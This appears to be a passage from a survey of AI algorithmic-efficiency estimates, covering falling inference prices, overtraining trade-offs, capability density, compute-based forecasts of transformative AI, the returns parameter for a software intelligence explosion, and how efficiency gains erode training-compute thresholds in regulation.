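That result is for models given one attempt at each puzzle. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning did little or nothing to improve the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The CEG of the same training can therefore drop from high to almost none when a test allows 16 answers instead of one.

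## Falling compute and prices for running models

Running a trained model is called inference. It takes about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, however much compute was used to train it. Developers can use more compute in training to produce a model that needs less to run, so inference can become more efficient while training becomes less efficient, and researchers have to measure the two separately. The main estimate for inference is that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 3x a year, excluding hardware improvements. The usual figure for training is also about 3x a year, but the inference figure is based on prices and doesn't measure the same thing.

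### Training longer to run more cheaply

A developer who expects heavy use can overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule. The extra training compute this requires can be calculated from the Chinchilla scaling law. The table compares a model that has the best split between parameters and text with smaller models that reach the same loss.

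| Parameters, and compute per token | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4x | 1.2x |
| 1/4 | 12x | 2.9x |
| 1/8 | about 800x | about 100x |

Halving the model's size once requires almost no extra training compute, but shrinking it further requires steeply more. Below about a tenth of the original size, the formula has no solution, because the loss from having too few parameters would exceed the original model's entire reducible loss.

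Suppose the original model has 5 billion parameters and took $10^{22}$ FLOP to train. The quarter-size version takes about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ more FLOP to train but saves $7.5 \times 10^9$ FLOP on every token it generates. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that gives 300 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, would generate that many tokens in just over eight days.

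Villalobos and Atkinson studied several trades of this kind in 2023. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten. The other usually has to grow by more than that. For overtraining, they estimated that a model could match Chinchilla with a tenth of the inference compute if its developer used 100 times the training compute, which is close to the last row of the table.

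Extra inference compute can also make up for less training compute, as it does for verifiers and reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* checked this against reasoning models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives the figure as 1.4. Compute probably increased less than the number of tokens, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token.

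### Prices at a fixed score

Companies rarely publish how many operations their models use per answer, but they do publish prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected the lowest price for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model needed to complete a benchmark. This gives the price of a whole test run, which accounts for models whose tokens are cheaper but which need more of them.

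They then fitted

$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{y}{1-y} + \beta_2 t$$

where $y$ is the benchmark score and $t$ is the date in years. Holding the score fixed, the price falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. The main version leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

To estimate algorithmic progress from falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues had to remove two other causes of the decline, competition and cheaper hardware. They used only open-weight models to limit the effect of competition. The owner of a closed model can charge far more than it costs to run, and may cut that margin when rivals appear. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so its price should stay closer to the cost of running it. To account for cheaper hardware, they used an estimate that the cost of a given amount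 of chip performance falls 30% a year, which means dividing the annual factor of price decline by $1/0.7$, or 1.43.

| Models | GPQA Diamond (90% interval) | Competition mathematics (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, beaten ones left out | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) |
| Open-weight only | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) |
| Open-weight, hardware removed | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |
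| Same, with beaten models included | 0.85x (0.4x to 1.7x) | 1.9x (1.0x to 3.6x) |

The 3x figure comes from the third row. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 3.2x value in its model of automated research, which depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of models. With every open-weight model included, the GPQA estimate is below 1x, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test. That is reasonable, and a buyer would usually pick the cheapest adequate model anyway. But the 3x is therefore a rate for the best available models on one test, much like estimates of catch-up progress in training compute.

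### What the remaining 3x contains

The hardware adjustment is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 4.6 by 1.49 gives 3.1x, so the newer figure hardly changes the result. But the growth was uneven, and Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If the prices of open-weight models had fully reflected that gain, only 2.4x would remain for algorithms. The true adjustment is probably smaller, since providers also keep running older chips.

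These figures also use the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, but how fast a model runs depends on memory and networking too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6x. Some of the fall in prices that looks like algorithmic progress may therefore come from chips that are better suited to inference.

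Even after a perfect adjustment for hardware, price changes would not reflect only the number of operations, because busier chips and lower-precision arithmetic also reduce prices. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held fixed. However, that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it equals only about 1.8x a year.

Steven Byrnes accepts the 3x figure and argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, developers use them to train better small ones, which reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. If so, a developer gets this saving at little extra cost only if it has already built the large model for other reasons.

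### Price declines of 9x to 900x a year

Other estimates show prices falling much faster. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year across six benchmarks, with a median of 50. For each benchmark and score, they took the models that set a new low price and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price.

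The figure of 900x per year seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. That trend line covers four models over seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens to Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, but nobody observed a 900-fold fall over a full year.

Raw price declines include the effects of hardware improvements and competition, which can be divided out. The hardware factor is again 1.43x. The competition factor can be roughly measured by dividing the price decline for all models by the decline for open-weight models. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, this ratio is 1.2x on GPQA Diamond and 2.5x on competition mathematics. The table uses the larger of these two ratios.

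| Yearly fall in price | With hardware removed | With shrinking margins also removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9x | 6.3x | 2.5x |
| 50x | 35x | 14x |
| 900x | 630x | 250x |

The lowest estimate ends up near 3x, but the median is still more than four times too high. Some of the remaining gap comes from pricing tokens instead of whole test runs. Epoch AI calculated six of its trends both ways, and in the most extreme case the price per token fell 400x a year while the cost of the test fell 200x. Epoch AI also excluded reasoning models, which generate many more tokens, so the two methods cover different models.

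The measured rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31x a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7x for the lowest. They also suggest that Epoch AI's earlier data, from 2022 and 2023, reflect unusually fast progress at the start of a new technology. But when Epoch AI removed the data from before 2024, its median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year.

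Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, very roughly 5x to 10x a year. It says the earlier study isn't ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contaminated benchmarks. In its example from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3x over those eight months, or about 5x a year.

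### The best models cost more to run

The cost of running the best models can rise even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year, because records came from larger models and longer reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI.

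Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress came from spending more on inference by holding the price of running each test fixed. With this adjustment, GPQA scores improved about half as fast among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The adjustment made no difference for the seven models that set records, but seven is too few to be conclusive. Higher spending explained much less of the progress on the mathematics and software tests.

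### Capability per parameter

A different way to measure inference efficiency is to count parameters, which largely determine the compute per token. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\text{effective parameters}}{\text{actual parameters}}$$

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 2-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

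To build the reference, Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law for the loss on benchmark answers. Models this small mostly score no better than chance, so the team used larger open models to convert loss into scores. They then calculated how many parameters the reference would need if trained on 1 trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density followed

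$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

with $A \approx 0.007$ per day. Density therefore doubled every $\ln 2/0.007 \approx 99$ days, or 3.3 months, which is about 12x a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B about four months later with 35% of the parameters. (MiniCPM comes from ModelBest and Tsinghua University, where the researchers work.)

Density ignores how much text a model trained on, so it does not measure training efficiency. In the overtraining table, the quarter-size model has four times the density of the original, yet it takes 2.9 times as much compute to train and uses no new algorithm. Developers overtrained small models more and more heavily over this period, which would have raised density even without better algorithms.

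The trend also follows only the densest model at each date. If benchmark scores partly reflect luck or preparation for the test, the record-setting models will tend to be those whose scores most overstate their ability, and the best score will look more extreme as developers release more small models. All five benchmarks were public, so test questions or close copies could have entered the training data. Small models could benefit most from this, because a few extra points can greatly increase their effective parameters. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

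They also found that models made by pruning (removing parameters) or distillation usually had lower density than the originals. This does not necessarily contradict Byrnes's explanation for falling prices, because a distilled model can be less dense than the large model it came from and still beat earlier models of its own size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the densing law on factual knowledge, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months, it would grow about tenfold a year, and models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. They gained about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Density rose on reasoning benchmarks, however, which suggests that developers have found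 ways to get better reasoning from the same number of parameters but not to store more facts in them.

Epoch AI expects that models below some size cannot be capable general agents, however they are distilled. This may limit further gains, since at 12x a year a model with 500 million parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model after two years. Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the savings may be smaller in ordinary work than in any of these estimates.

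## How forecasts and policy use the estimates

Forecasters use efficiency rates to estimate when a developer could train an AI system with some capability that no system has yet. They guess how much effective compute the capability needs, then calculate how soon the largest training run will use that much. In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the usual formula:

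$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

"Software" is the number of FLOP with 2020 algorithms that one FLOP with current algorithms is worth. Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of $G$, and hardware, spending and software improve by yearly factors of $h$, $s$ and $a$. The wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\log G}{\log h + \log s + \log a}$$

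Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the same three trends with an estimate of the compute needed and lets users change each of them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", also written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy.

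For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. A colleague's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate than 16 months, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, a gain of only 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Cotra also capped the total future saving at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

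Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints Cotra's reasons. Large groups of researchers can directly optimize a narrow, well-defined benchmark like ImageNet, but they can't tune methods on a transformative model before one exists, so any savings have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra reported spending the least time on this part of the forecast and expected many readers to change the numbers.

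The efficiency growth rate that Cotra and Davidson expected now looks much too slow. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a review by John Crox, reports that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Efficiency grew 3.0x a year instead of the expected 1.3x, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI.

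Astral Codex Ten blames the choice of AlexNet as a target, saying it was too easy. But the unadjusted 16-month figure, 1.7x a year, would have been closer than the one Cotra used. The comparison also doesn't test Cotra's argument for slowing the rate down, because the usual 3x figure comes from loss on a few standard texts, the sort of narrow measure that Cotra distrusted.

Faster efficiency gains don't guarantee an earlier forecast date if the other inputs change too. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records expected the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet result to halve every 1.6 years, which is faster than Cotra assumed. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the tournament's forecasts into Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090 because the forecasters also expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls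 in hardware prices. Cotra had meanwhile moved her own median to 2040.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model used Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but added the effect of AI on research and allowed more spending on training. Its median year for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model.

The main subject of the report was "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version of the model, in which AI did no research, effective compute grew 5x a year at first and later 2.5x, and takeoff lasted about eight years. The median takeoff was about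 three years when the model included uncertainty about the inputs and let AI automate part of the research and the economy.

Davidson estimated that software was improving at roughly one doubling a year at the time. That is faster than Cotra's rate and doesn't match the 1.3x that Astral Codex Ten gives for both forecasts. In Davidson's full model, the rate varies with how much research people and AI systems do.

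### Moving the rate from 2x to 6x

The table shows the effect on a forecast date, assuming a constant rate. It gives the number of years effective compute takes to grow 10,000-fold, which is Davidson's best guess for the takeoff gap.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Efficiency grows 2x | Efficiency grows 3x | Efficiency grows 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1x (the recent trend) | 4.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.9 years |
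| 1.3x (cheaper hardware, flat spending) | 9.6 years | 6.8 years | 4.5 years |
| None | 13.3 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

On the recent trend, raising the assumed efficiency gain from 2x to 6x a year brings the date forward by a year and a half, so a forecast made at the end of 2026 would move from spring 2031 to autumn 2029. The shift is proportional to the size of the gap on a logarithmic scale. For the 12 orders of magnitude that Cotra's forecast had to cover, the time needed would fall by four and a half years, from 13.1 years to 8.6.

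The efficiency rate matters most in the bottom row, where physical compute stops growing, but that row is also the least reliable. If part of the measured gain comes from algorithms that work better at larger scales, efficiency won't keep growing 6x a year on a fixed amount of compute. A forecast of new capabilities also needs a rate for frontier progress, not a catch-up rate like MIRI's 60x.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

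If AI systems do the research, efficiency gains can feed on themselves. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. On the other hand, ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Forecasters compare the two effects with the returns parameter:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

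If $r$ is 2, each doubling of all the research done so far brings two doublings of efficiency.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and none of their work is duplicated. For efficiency to double, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Research then goes twice as fast, because there are twice as many researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

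times as long as the one before. With $r = 1$, this factor is 1 and efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace. With $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress fades. With $r = 2$, each takes 0.71 times as long. If the first took a year, the whole infinite series would be over in 3.4 years. A real process would run into physical limits first, but it would have accelerated without any new hardware. Writers on the subject call this a software intelligence explosion.

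Measuring $r$ is difficult. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence and describes the existing data and models as flawed.

### Tadepalli's estimate

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, pools four estimates of efficiency growth, given as continuous rates in log points per year.

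| Estimate | Rate | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.17 | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Pretraining of language models | 0.99 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Image classification | 0.92 | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Language-model innovations whose gain is constant | 0.09 | 1.1x | 1/6 |

Inference gets half the weight because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers a company can have. The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5x a year, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02 (1.5x to 7.5x). Staff at leading AI companies, Tadepalli's measure of research input, grew at a rate of 0.86. That gives

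$$r = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

The break-even point is thus an efficiency gain of $e^{0.86}$, or about 2.4x, a year. Published estimates fall on both sides of it. With the same staff growth, the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured in small models gives an $r$ of about 0.5, and the 6x from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 2.1. Leaving out the 0.09 and keeping the other weights in proportion gives 1.26.

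The denominator of $r$, the growth rate of research inputs, is just as uncertain. Counting experiment compute as an input makes that rate about 1.15 and lowers $r$ to 0.8. Using staff across the whole sector, which grew only about 23% a year, raises $r$ above 4. The estimates also cover different periods, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and three of the four efficiency estimates start in 2012.

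The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough to keep the tasks only people can do from becoming a bottleneck. The returns for this condition are 3.45 at baseline, well above 1. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80%.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability and emphasizes how much of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. These shares depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose. The range for research inputs, 0.64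 to 1.15, is fairly narrow and excludes the 23% figure, so the denominator may contribute more to the uncertainty than these results suggest.

An $r$ of 1.07 would also mean that progress accelerates very gradually. Under the simple formula, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last. After ten doublings, which make a thousandfold gain, efficiency would be doubling about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could slow research down, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could speed it up.

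### Do scale-dependent gains inflate r?

If the gains from the transformer and other scale-dependent innovations grew because training runs grew, that part of the growth wouldn't occur in an explosion on fixed hardware. Including it in the numerator of $r$ would then make an explosion look more likely than it is.

The correction could be large enough to move $r$ across the threshold. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, Forethought's doubling time of seven months with growing compute implies an $r$ of about 1.4, while its doubling time of 13 months with fixed compute implies about 0.7. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes from Gundlach and colleagues' research that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be slow.

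Davidson accepts the direction of the argument but thinks the effect is small under the method AI companies probably use to measure progress. A company can compare this year's algorithms with last year's. Both include old innovations like the transformer, so those cancel out. Only one year's growth in compute can then inflate the result, and only for the new algorithms. Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of 10x a year come from such comparisons.

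To remove the remaining bias, Davidson proposes that companies test the new algorithms with last year's compute instead of this year's. In Davidson's example of the 2025 and 2026 models, which uses invented numbers, this lowers the gain from 3.3x to 2.5x. With Tadepalli's staff growth, $r$ would drop from 1.4 to about 1.1. A reduction of that size, about a quarter, would take Tadepalli's own estimate of $r$ from just above 1 to below it (1.07 to 0.8).

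Davidson's reply also depends on a recalculation that needs data companies have not published, which Davidson wants them to release. The reply doesn't resolve the objection to the public estimates, several of which compare models across a decade of growing compute.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger scales make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, an explosion that started when training runs had reached $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many improvements that are useless today. Past rates would then be a poor guide, since they could overstate or understate future progress.

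*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses new evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic. It divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. This counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already blocks any speedup, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later.

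Davidson also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of the third step, since the same research effort must then have brought more progress. That only follows if the gain can continue, and part of it may be a one-off if nostalgebraist is right that the speedup came from the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. Overall, Davidson thinks an explosion has become moderately more likely but "still could go either way".

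### How long a compute threshold keeps its meaning

Efficiency gains are a problem for rules based on training compute because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of $a$ each year, it will need $10^{25}$ FLOP after $\ln 10 / \ln a$ years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
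|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6x | 1.3 years | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 60x | 0.6 years | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ |

The right row depends on the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to know when smaller companies could reproduce a dangerous capability, it needs a catch-up rate. MIRI's 60x is the high end, and its median of 16x would give ten months. A frontier rate is more suitable for identifying the first system with a new capability. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would already have missed some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier.

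Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to choose a rate. If they lowered it 3x a year while the compute needed for the original capability fell 6x a year, then after three years a model could have that capability with an eighth of the threshold compute. If the two rates were swapped, the rule would cover models trained with only an eighth of the compute needed for that capability.

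Forethought discusses a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP. Its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year, so they would also ban some AI research, a measure they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

If most gains depend on scale, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer and the research ban would be less necessary. At Forethought's rate for fixed compute, the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss falls tenfold in 3.6 years, compared with 1.9 years at its rate for growing compute. But these rates leave out distillation and most post-training. Better data might also weaken a cap faster than these rates imply. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped at small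 scales but stopped helping at large ones, so a cap would keep developers in the range where filtering works.

The opposite policy is to let training runs grow while slowing algorithmic research. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would let the largest runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts this would work because larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice.

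Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency growth directly, because an explosion cannot occur in the model if $r$ for efficiency stays at or below 1. At the baseline estimate, this would mean lowering $r$ by about 6%, or slowing efficiency growth from 2.5x to 2.4x a year, a difference too small for any published method to measure.
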